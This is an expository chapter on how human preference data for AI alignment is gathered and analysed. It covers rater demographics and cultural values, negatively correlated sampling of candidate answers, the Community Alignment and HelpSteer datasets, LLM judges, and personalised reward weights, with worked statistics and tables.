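Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, compared several datasets. Among 1,062 candidate records they found only eight safety datasets that report both where raters come from and their demographics. They started from a simple statistical model:

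rating = overall average + rater's tendency + item's tendency + error

The researchers then checked how much less raters' tendencies, meaning how harsh each person is across all items, varied once the model included each rater's group. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average. Adding cultural zone instead, meaning a group of countries with similar values in international surveys, reduced it by 5.08%. Each addition improved the model significantly in six of the eight datasets, so the effects are probably real, but about 95% of the variance between raters remained after either addition.

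This method measures only whether a group is harsher overall, so it can miss differences between groups. A group that is stricter than others about insults to religion but more lenient about sexual content could look average. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also compared groups on individual items. They divided countries into four groups, based on whether people there hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they put more weight on security or self-expression. They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. In most datasets, roughly 10% of items qualified. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. Among raters from countries that put self-expression first, all five from traditional countries marked it as harmful, and none of the eight from secular countries did.

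The 10% is a rough estimate. An item rated by only two groups, with three raters in each, counts toward it if two raters in one group vote "unsafe" and none in the other do. The share drops to about 3% under a stricter threshold. Even so, a developer who recruits raters from only one group of countries may overlook some content that people elsewhere find harmful.

Other work also finds that demographics explain little. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measures the link between raters' backgrounds and their labels for harmful posts about US elections, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.17 between ideology and the label "hate speech", and 0.07 between party affiliation and the label "conspiracy". In a test on sexist tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance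 in labels to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error combined. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful content, so it is weaker evidence about tastes such as warmth or bluntness, where background might matter more or less.

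### What quotas can guarantee

A small share of variance can still contain a gap that matters. Suppose that 70% of one group and 50% of an equally large second group prefer the warm answer to the panicking speaker, which makes 60% overall. For a choice between two options, the variance is p × (1 − p), so

total variance = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

variance between groups = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

share explained by group = 0.01 / 0.24 ≈ 4%

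Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of the first and 50% of the second prefer warm answers. That gap would be large in an opinion poll, but group membership explains only 4% of the variance in preferences, because most of the disagreement is between members of the same group. Recruiting raters only from the first group would overstate overall support for warmth by ten points, and a quota for each group prevents that error. However, a developer who used the quota data to give everyone in the first group warm answers would give 30% of them answers they don't prefer.

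Quotas guarantee that a certain number of people with a listed attribute take part, but not that these people are typical. A 70-year-old who does paid studies in English on Prolific may differ from most other 70-year-olds in ways that no age quota corrects. Separate quotas for age and gender also don't control how the two combine. A sample of 50 younger women and 50 older men meets quotas of half women and half older people without including a single older woman. The attributes that matter most may not be on the list at all. Saakyan and colleagues point to earlier findings that moral values predict safety judgments better than demographics do, but recruiting people by their values is harder and more expensive.

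### Checking a pool for gaps

Developers can find many gaps with simple counts if they have recorded who the raters are and which judgments each rater made.

1. **Compare the raters with the reference population.** In the survey of Anthropic's crowd workers, 66% had a college degree, against 33% in the US census, so graduates were present at twice their usual rate. Only two of the 143 respondents were 65 or older, an age group that makes up more than a fifth of American adults. Missing answers are a gap as well. Ganguli and colleagues have demographic details for 115 of their 324 workers, and because the survey was anonymous, they could not link anyone's background to their work.
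2. **Count judgments as well as people.** An effective number of raters is 1 divided by the sum of each person's squared share of the data. If 100 people contribute equally, it is 100. About 50 of the 324 workers made about 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's project, which gives an effective number of at most 77.
3. **Look at combinations.** Despite the plan for equal groups, the final DICES pool of 104 had 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. With 12 groups, some contain too few people for any reliable estimate.
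4. **Repeat the counts after quality control.** The DICES filter removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. Careless work may have been unevenly spread. But Homan and colleagues report that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one of the warning signs, so the team should check by hand whether a filter is removing a viewpoint, as they did.
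5. **Leave a group out.** If several groups have rated the same items, the developer can drop one group at a time and see whether the preferred answers or the chosen model change. The InstructGPT test on unseen raters does not do this, because those raters came from the same pool as the others. For cultural differences, Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording where raters were born or have lived longest, since their current country may reflect a recent move.

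If a whole group is missing from a dataset, no calculation can recover its members' views. The developer has to recruit at least a small sample of them and have them rate some of the same items as the other raters.

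## Choosing the prompts and the answers they compare

Even perfectly recruited raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about allowing time to heal. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious rater picks the one with the best wording, and the dataset records a preference about wording, however many religious raters take part. Zhang and colleagues use this example to motivate the Community Alignment dataset.

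Developers usually get candidate answers by running one or more models several times on the same prompt, with each run independent of the others. If a model gives a religious answer 5% of the time, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

so about four out of five raters never see one. If the model gives such an answer 1% of the time, the chance falls to 4%.

### What 15,000 people chose

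Zhang and colleagues first ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how much this matters for ordinary requests. Participants could describe a better answer if they liked none of those offered, and they also wrote their own answers to four prompts. Two dimensions from the World Values Survey stood out. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, diversity, a say in decisions).

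For the main survey, YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each country. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as asking who the Normans were or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each person saw 20 prompts, with four short answers to each from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. To get the other three, the researchers prompted the model for answers that differed and picked by hand one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer. About 70% of the prompts used the two dimensions above, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

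A secular-rational choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and a person's score was the average of their choices. The other dimension worked the same way, with self-expression as 1, so each person could be plotted as a point in a square. In every country the points clustered around the middle, but many people fell into each quarter.

Then 21 models answered the same prompts freely. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now outdated. An LLM judge compared each answer with the balanced answer people had seen and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. The judge was right on 80 to 91% of the hand-labelled answers from the survey. Nearly all the models fell in the secular-rational, self-expression quarter in English, but some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

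The study's headline figure is that the models' English answers match only 41% of people's preferences. To compute it, the researchers took the lowest score of any model on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both:

share matched = people at or above both minimums / all people

If the minimums were 0.55 and 0.60, someone with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would count, but someone with 0.9 and 0.4 would not. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 41% of people would choose a model's answer. A single outlying model can also inflate the figure by enlarging the region for all 21.

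In another respect it probably exaggerates the mismatch. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer, which usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values and so gave people two options on the same side. But people chose the default 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Including these choices shifts scores towards self-expression, although many people still lean towards survival values and the traditional–secular scores stay balanced. The 41% figure evidently understates how many people ordinary model behaviour suits, though about four in ten American choices still went to a different answer.

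The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, and an American who chose the default at the usual rate had only five or six scored choices across both. Someone with no leaning, who picks at random three times on one dimension, has a 37% chance of scoring one third or lower. Each model's score averages over many more prompts, so chance affects it much less. This difference must explain part of the contrast between people's scattered scores and the models' tightly clustered ones.

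The answers were also unusual because the researchers had chosen them to differ in values. The survey shows that people divide over these values when given such a choice, but it can't show how many would have wanted a traditional answer about electronics if none had been offered.

A simpler measurement supports the main conclusion without relying on average scores. Zhang and colleagues had each model write sets of four independent answers and counted how many sets contained at least one answer of a given kind. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably help, since more random wording can still express the same values.

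### Asking for four answers at once

The models can write traditional answers, but they rarely do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In the simplest version, this takes a single request to a single model:

1. The model receives the user's prompt and an instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each.
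2. It writes one answer, for example a secular one.
3. That answer is now part of the text the model is continuing. Together with the instruction, it makes another secular answer less likely than it would be in a fresh run.
4. Software splits the text at the markers, and the rater sees four separate answers.

For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested starting with five minutes of work, and one said that life isn't all about productivity. A rater's choice among the second four reveals something about their attitude to work.

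Across the survey prompts, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither type. Still, 40% of sets had no traditional answer.

### What models learned from each kind of candidate

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better candidate answers lead to better training. They took the opening messages from PRISM and used three sets of candidates: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that Llama generated together through negatively correlated sampling. An LLM judge replaced the human raters and always chose the answer that best expressed one value, such as tradition.

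On each version of the data they trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four methods. Prompt steering shows the model ten chosen answers as examples and leaves its parameters alone. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate chosen answers. The third method is DPO. The fourth, GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new answers and the judge scores them against a candidate from the dataset. Finally, the same judge compared the adapted model with the original on 608 unseen prompts. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for DPO, with the smaller model first:

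| Value to learn | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

With independent candidate answers, most win rates stayed close to chance. When four answers express a value equally, the judge has no basis for preferring one. The researchers broke such ties arbitrarily, which added noise to the training data. Drawing answers from 21 models helped only a little because the models have similar leanings.

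Negatively correlated sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. After fine-tuning, most win rates were between about 70% and 90%. Those for secular-rational values were lower, at 55 to 70%, perhaps because the original models already expressed these values. Prompt steering was much weaker for most values. The smaller model won only 43% of comparisons when it had to express survival values, fewer than with PRISM's original answers.

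Using one judge both to choose answers and to grade the result does little to weaken the negative result, although it might look circular. The judge was far from perfect, scoring 86% on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other in 120 hand-labelled comparisons. But if even a judge that applies a single value to thousands of prompts can't pass that value on by choosing among ordinary candidates, people with mixed motives are unlikely to do better.

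The benefit of the new method is less certain. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to reflect diverse values and had the judge measure values. They acknowledge that they tested only two dimensions, and nobody has shown that the same instruction would produce the choice between warmth and bluntness that the panicking speaker needs. The GRPO results also need some caution. Models trained on independent candidates tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often held them closer to their starting point to prevent this, which would itself lower their win rates. But the DPO runs used nearly the same settings throughout and show a similar improvement.

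### The Community Alignment dataset

The public dataset applies this method with human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four answers, in conversations of two to four turns. About two thirds are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. All four answers come from negatively correlated sampling, except in the opening turn, where one is Llama's default. The instruction also bans openings such as "As a X", which would reveal the perspective behind an answer.

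Unlike OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, Community Alignment's raters had to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. They also explained their choices in writing for 44% of comparisons.

The design still has gaps. A single model, Llama, wrote all the candidates, so a "traditional" answer is Llama's imitation of one and might sound stilted to a traditional person. Llama also drafted the shared prompts that many raters answered, and it was instructed to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and civil rights. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the shared prompts, which let researchers measure disagreement directly, mostly cover less divisive topics.

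### How prompts change the disagreement

The same raters can agree or disagree depending on the subject of the prompts and answers. When raters disagree about when the Normans invaded England, at least one of them has made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls such disagreement noise and recommends fixing the errors or the guidelines. Where raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, it treats disagreement as signal that researchers should keep. Many prompts produce both kinds of disagreement, since raters who agree on the facts about the Normans may still prefer answers of different lengths.

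Everyday prompts can hide differences between countries. Answers to the World Values Survey's questions about God, abortion and national pride vary widely from country to country. Zhang and colleagues used the same value dimensions with requests for jokes, travel tips and writing help, and found little difference between countries but a lot within each one. A developer who tested only everyday prompts might conclude that nationality hardly matters, which could be true for travel tips but not for abortion. Prompts should therefore come from the situations in which people will use the model, with extra prompts on rare but divisive subjects.

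Vague prompts create another kind of disagreement. One survey prompt was "Help me talk to my mom." A rater who imagines a quarrel and one who imagines a serious illness may choose different answers, even if they would agree on the answer in either case. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, notes that underspecified tasks allow several valid interpretations and lead to systematic differences between raters. Adding a sentence of context to the prompt would show whether raters still disagree.

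Value-laden prompts reveal more of the disagreement that pluralistic alignment is meant to address, but people may not have settled views on them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which the same PRISM participant rated an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once. In one case, the answer merely repeated the prompt, and the participant scored it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The study classified all the inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no real opinion behind them. On value-laden content, most inconsistencies seemed to come from preferences that people constructed while answering. This pattern is tentative because there were few repeated ratings, but it is a reason to ask some raters the same question twice, especially about values.

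Differences between whole datasets show how much the setting can matter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether people prefer answers that validate what the user has said. They applied the same LLM judge to HH-RLHF, votes from Arena and Community Alignment:

| Dataset | Preferred answer validates more | Equal | Preferred answer validates less |
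|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Subtracting the last column from the first gives an apparent preference for validation of 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Part of this difference arises because the two candidate answers were equally validating in 70% of Community Alignment pairs. Answers can differ in values while agreeing with the user to the same degree. Among the pairs that did differ in validation, people preferred the more validating answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

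The rest of the difference could come from the raters, the prompts or the instructions. When users made invalid moral claims, the preference for validation was 23.4 points in Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters compare models in an open ranking, while Community Alignment's raters were told to choose by their own values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who answers, what they see and what they have to judge. Because all three vary at once, their comparison can't show how much each contributes.

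*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much the strength of preferences varies within a dataset, and generally found the most variation in Community Alignment and the least in HH-RLHF. That fits the idea that varied raters and value-laden prompts reveal more diversity, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts either. A clean test would give the same raters several kinds of prompt with the same instructions.

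### Choices people make in use

What raters say they prefer may differ from what helps them or what they would choose for themselves. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) tested this with memory aids for learning vocabulary. When learners compared two mnemonics directly, their choice matched the one that helped people learn faster in 41% of 59 pairs. When they rated mnemonics separately, their ratings matched it in 51% of 73 pairs. These samples are small, but a model trained on such preferences could learn to write mnemonics that people like but that don't help them remember.

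In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) recorded the choices people made while playing six story games. The players were unpaid members of Xbox Insiders, a programme for trying out unreleased games and features. GPT-4o wrote the stories, and at each turning point the player chose what would happen next, usually from four options. The published data contains 44,226 choices by 8,167 players, along with the options they rejected.

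The designers also had to keep the options from being too alike, so they had an LLM compare each new option with earlier ones in the story by type of action, complexity, physicality and outcome. If the new option was too similar, the system discarded it and wrote another.

Xu and colleagues summarise the choices using entropy, which measures how evenly votes are spread. If p is the share of players who choose each option,

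entropy = −sum of p × ln(p)

Four equally popular options give an entropy of ln(4) ≈ 1.39. The average in Rushes was 1.04, roughly what 2.8 equally popular options would give, so players favoured some options without all choosing the same one. This average somewhat overstates how much they agreed, because small groups look one-sided by chance. At a turning point that only two players reach, entropy can't exceed 0.69 even if both choose at random.

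Low entropy also doesn't show whether individual players have lasting tastes. Xu and colleagues tested this by predicting each player's later choices from earlier ones. Always guessing the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A statistical method that infers tastes from the choices of similar players reached 37.7%, but its small advantage over guessing the most popular option could be partly chance, since the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 34.2% when given the player's history. Predictions were right 39% of the time for players with a history in the same game, against 29% for players with a history only in other games, so a taste for action in a science-fiction story, for example, may not carry over to a mystery.

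Choices like these avoid the artificial setting of a rating task, but they measure something narrower than approval. Someone who enjoys betraying an ally in a game may not want a chatbot to recommend betrayal. Xu and colleagues warn that optimising for engagement can produce addictive designs. Their players were also English-speaking volunteers who were used to games, so the data is weak evidence of what anyone else prefers. Players choosing from the menu could still pick only endings that GPT-4o had generated.

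### Testing whether candidates are too alike

A common automated check turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the cosine similarity between answers, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) treated scores above 0.8 as evidence that models were converging on the same answers, using answers to unrelated prompts, which score around 0.1, as its baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this baseline is too low. Two answers to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than this comparison explains, but a high score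 doesn't prove that two answers express the same idea.

A lower similarity score doesn't prove that answers contain different ideas either. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded prompts to ask 15 models for more original metaphors. The embeddings became more varied, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. Counting ideas is more informative. Of 750 metaphors for time that the models wrote for the plain prompt, 80.5% used a river. Four answers drawn at random from that pool would all use a river about 42% of the time (0.805⁴), and a rater would then have only river metaphors to compare.

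These findings suggest a test that a developer can run on perhaps 100 prompts before paying for a full dataset:

1. Ask people from the reference population to write or describe the answer they would want. This can reveal options that neither the models nor the developer considered. The developer has to check that people wrote the answers themselves, since Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a pilot after suspecting that language models had produced most of the submissions.
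2. List the differences that appear in these answers, such as religious or secular, warm or blunt, short or detailed. Have people label the candidates without knowing which method produced them.
3. For each kind of answer, calculate coverage = candidate sets with at least one such answer / all candidate sets. If 30% of people want a religious answer to the prompt about loss, but only 5% of the sets for it contain one, the candidates are too alike in a way that matters.
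4. Add the missing kind of answer to some sets and show the old and new versions to similar groups of raters. If a fifth of raters choose the addition, the original sets were hiding their preference. If hardly anyone does, the omission probably cost little.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial alternative for datasets that already exist. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks data down into features people can interpret, to separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If raters seem indifferent to warmth, a developer can then check whether they ever had a choice between a warm answer and a blunt one.

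## Rating answers on several dimensions

A choice between two answers doesn't record the rater's reasons, so a reward model can learn the wrong ones. For example, if longer answers are better on average, it may learn to reward length even where the extra text is useless. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, raters instead score every answer on several scales, so that a model can learn to recognise verbosity separately from quality.

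### Five scores per answer

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 use the same five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness is the overall quality of the answer, meaning how well it does what the user was looking for.
- Correctness covers both accuracy and completeness.
- Coherence is how clear and consistent the answer is.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert.
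- Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer to a long and detailed one, relative to what the prompt calls for.

Higher scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mean a better answer. The scores for complexity and verbosity only describe the answer, so a 4 for verbosity is not better than a 1.

The scales still overlap. In one example from HelpSteer2's guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. "No" and a full sentence saying there are none both get 4 for correctness, but "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while the full sentence gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Scoring the shorter answer higher is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, but it means the helpfulness score already includes a judgment about length, which comes partly from NVIDIA's guidelines.

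Raters don't fully agree on the descriptive scales either. In the finished HelpSteer2 data, kappa is 0.79 for helpfulness but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. Part of the gap exists because the team removed answers with conflicting helpfulness ratings, but even before that, kappa was lower for verbosity (0.34) than for helpfulness (0.47). Raters had to judge length against what a user would expect, and they probably had different ideas of what that was.

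### What the correlations mean for a user

Wang and colleagues report the correlation between each attribute and helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
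| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.94, so they share about 88% of their variance (0.94²). A user who cares about correctness is therefore well served by a model trained on helpfulness alone. But few answers in the data can be very correct and unhelpful, or the reverse, so the dataset provides little evidence about users who would weigh the two differently.

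The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity scores is 0.06, so they share only about 0.4% of their variance. A user who prefers longer or shorter answers therefore needs the separate verbosity score to find them, because helpfulness scores barely predict verbosity.

People may still care about length even though the correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's raters less, and they welcome it because models trained on the data won't learn that longer is better. However, the correlation would also be close to zero if half the raters liked long answers and half liked short ones, or if most people preferred a medium length. The answers were also longer, averaging about 1,500 characters in HelpSteer2 compared with 500 in HelpSteer, and extra detail probably improves a terse answer more than a long one. Calculating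 the correlation separately for each rater would show whether opposite tastes are cancelling out.

### From five scores to one

The HelpSteer2 reward model predicts five scores, one per attribute, instead of a single score. Training minimizes the squared difference between these predictions and the raters' scores. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the predictions have a fixed meaning, so a helpfulness score of 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the question.

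To train a language model, though, the developer has to decide which answer is better overall. The HelpSteer2 team used a weighted sum:

training score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose the weights that best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with one answer in each pair marked as the right choice. For one of their models, they generated ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the preferred answer for DPO and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

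Helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide, so 1.45 of the total weight of 1.90 goes to what is practically a single quality. Verbosity and complexity have no weight. When the team tested its reward models on RewardBench, it included both, again with weights found by search, and verbosity received −0.4 in one model and −0.33 in the other. These negative weights penalise long answers because doing so improved the match with the benchmark, and they don't measure how many users want brevity.

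The extra scales may not be necessary for this purpose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The first scored 92.4% on RewardBench, and the second scored 93.0% without needing weights to combine the attributes. But RewardBench has one right answer per pair, so a model gets no credit for recognising that two users would choose differently. The result shows that the attributes add little to a single ranking for everybody, but it doesn't show whether they help predict how users' choices differ.

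### When a language model gives the scores

Human ratings on five scales are expensive. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the rater instead. They collected about 64,000 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing uncertainty where warranted) and helpfulness. They showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt together, with a description of each score, and required it to give reasons for its ratings.

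The researchers split quality into aspects to make the task less ambiguous. A reward model trained on the aspect scores predicted human choices slightly better than one trained on a single overall score, averaging 71.0% accuracy against 69.9% across four datasets. Most of the gain came from one dataset. GPT-4 also saw four answers together when it scored the aspects, but only one at a time when it gave overall scores, so seeing the answers together may have helped as much as splitting the task did.

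Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores into a single number, which was a choice to weight them equally. An answer that scores 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4, the same as an answer that scores 4 throughout. A user who needs reliable facts and a user who wants a lively draft would not see these answers as equivalent.

When three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with each of them about 60% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with one another (56%). It agreed with their majority verdict 69% of the time. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences. That is a weakness for studying diversity, because a judge that resembles the majority reveals little about people who disagree with the majority. The test also covered only overall verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people would agree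 with GPT-4's scores for honesty or truthfulness.

### What came after HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's next datasets replaced the attribute scores with written comments. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions wrote feedback on how helpful answers were, and separate groups of people used it to edit the answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used prompts and answers from the same project to collect 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 people. Raters chose the better of two answers, indicated how much better it was, and explained why in one or two sentences.

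Raters who write out their reasons can mention any quality, including ones that nobody thought to create a scale for. But a reward model trained only on their choices again has to infer how much each attribute matters, and the weights it learns can vary a lot. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the English-language part of the data and another on the multilingual part, then tested both on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When both answers were concise, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model and 78% for the multilingual one. The English model had learned a much stronger preference for length. Nobody had decided that length should count more in English, and the cause is unclear because the two parts of the data differ in their tasks, raters and labelling companies.

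Other researchers have lengthened the list of dimensions. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, trained models on 15 of them, including accuracy, candour, creativity and balanced perspectives, all scored by a language model. Their weights change from answer to answer:

weight of a dimension = exp(1 − its score) / sum of exp(1 − score) over all active dimensions

Each score lies between 0 and 1. If two dimensions score 0.9 and 0.3, the lower-scoring one gets 65% of the weight and the other gets 35%. This prevents an easy dimension from dominating training. But as Tong and colleagues point out, putting scores on the same numerical range doesn't make them comparable in meaning, and the scores don't determine how much accuracy is equivalent to 0.1 of creativity. Their rule also uses the same weights for every user.

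### Identical scores, opposite choices

Several dimensions give a fuller description of an answer, but they don't describe differences between people. Suppose that answers A and B both score 3 on correctness, and that A scores 4 on verbosity and B scores 1. Everyone accepts these scores. Each user values an answer at

value = correctness + w × verbosity

where w is the user's personal weight for length. One user likes detail and adds 0.2 per point, while another finds it tiring and subtracts 0.2.

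| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with w = +0.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | A |
| User with w = −0.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | B |
| Average weight, w = 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Tie |

The two users agree on how each answer scores on every dimension, but they choose different answers because they weight the dimensions differently. The dataset contains only scores, so collecting more ratings, or more accurate ones, would not capture this disagreement.

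The tie is wrong for each user, although it correctly describes the two together, since A wins half of their choices. If 60% of users like detail and 40% dislike it, the average weight is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. Answer A then wins 3.16 to 3.04, and a model that always picks the higher score gives everybody the long answer.

### Who sets the weights

Attribute scores help represent different people once the weights can also vary from person to person. Developers can vary the weights in three main ways, which have different data requirements.

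| Source of the weights | What the data must contain | How differences can still get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sets them once for everyone | Attribute scores, plus some target for choosing the weights | Opposite tastes cancel out, and majorities outvote minorities |
| Each user sets them | Attribute scores for many combinations of attributes | Users can't adjust what they can't put into words |
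| A model learns them from each person's choices | Several comparisons per person, labelled with an anonymous rater ID | The model misses tastes that its raters never showed |

Fixed weights are easy to apply and inspect, and they suit some attributes, such as correctness, because hardly anyone benefits from a personal setting that makes answers less correct.

HelpSteer was designed for SteerLM, a method with adjustable settings. One model predicts attribute scores for a large set of existing answers, and the language model then learns to write each answer given the prompt and those scores. Users can then request, say, a correctness of 4 and a verbosity of 1. A requested level can represent a person who wants medium length, whereas a weight on verbosity always favors either the longest or the shortest answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that requesting 2 for both verbosity and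 complexity gave better answers than requesting 4. They also warn that the data doesn't represent all combinations equally, so a model may handle an unusual request poorly.

Users also have to know what they want. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue that people often can't explain why they prefer one answer, and that their choices can reveal the reasons instead. Their reward model calculates

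reward for person h = w₁(h) × feature₁ + w₂(h) × feature₂ + …

The model learns a shared set of features from many raters' comparisons, and each person has their own weights on those features. For a new user, the model keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes about 30 comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. This is an easy test, since the simulated users follow the same kind of weighted sum as the model. The most useful result is that when they learned the features from pooled data, without rater IDs, and added personal weights afterwards, the model did no better than one with no personal weights. This may be because,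 as in the example with answers A and B, likes and dislikes of length can cancel out in pooled data, so the model doesn't learn to track length and later weighting can't restore it. Developers therefore need to keep rater IDs from the start.

Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a model's error on its raters can differ from its error on the whole population. For large numbers of raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

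√((W/n + B) / m)

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of judgments from each, W is how much the error varies within a person's judgments, and B is how much it varies between people. Suppose W and B are both 1. A budget of 1,000 judgments gives about 0.10 with 100 raters and 0.04 with 1,000 raters. Even unlimited judgments from the same 100 people would not bring the first figure below 0.10. More people are therefore worth more than more work from each person, although a model can't infer anyone's weights from a single choice.

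People may not be willing to answer 30 questions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to between 10 and 20 by always asking the question whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. Real users preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers in 67% of comparisons. The method learns the features from data in which several identified people judged answers to the same prompts.

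### The list decides what can differ

Personal weights can only capture differences in preference along dimensions that the dataset scores. If two answers have the same score on every attribute, the model predicts that every user will be indifferent between them, whatever the weights. The warm and the blunt answer to the panicking speaker could easily tie on all five HelpSteer attributes. A dataset with only those scales would then not record the disagreement, whoever the raters were. A longer list helps only if it includes the relevant dimensions, and none of the 15 in *STAGE* is explicitly about warmth or length.

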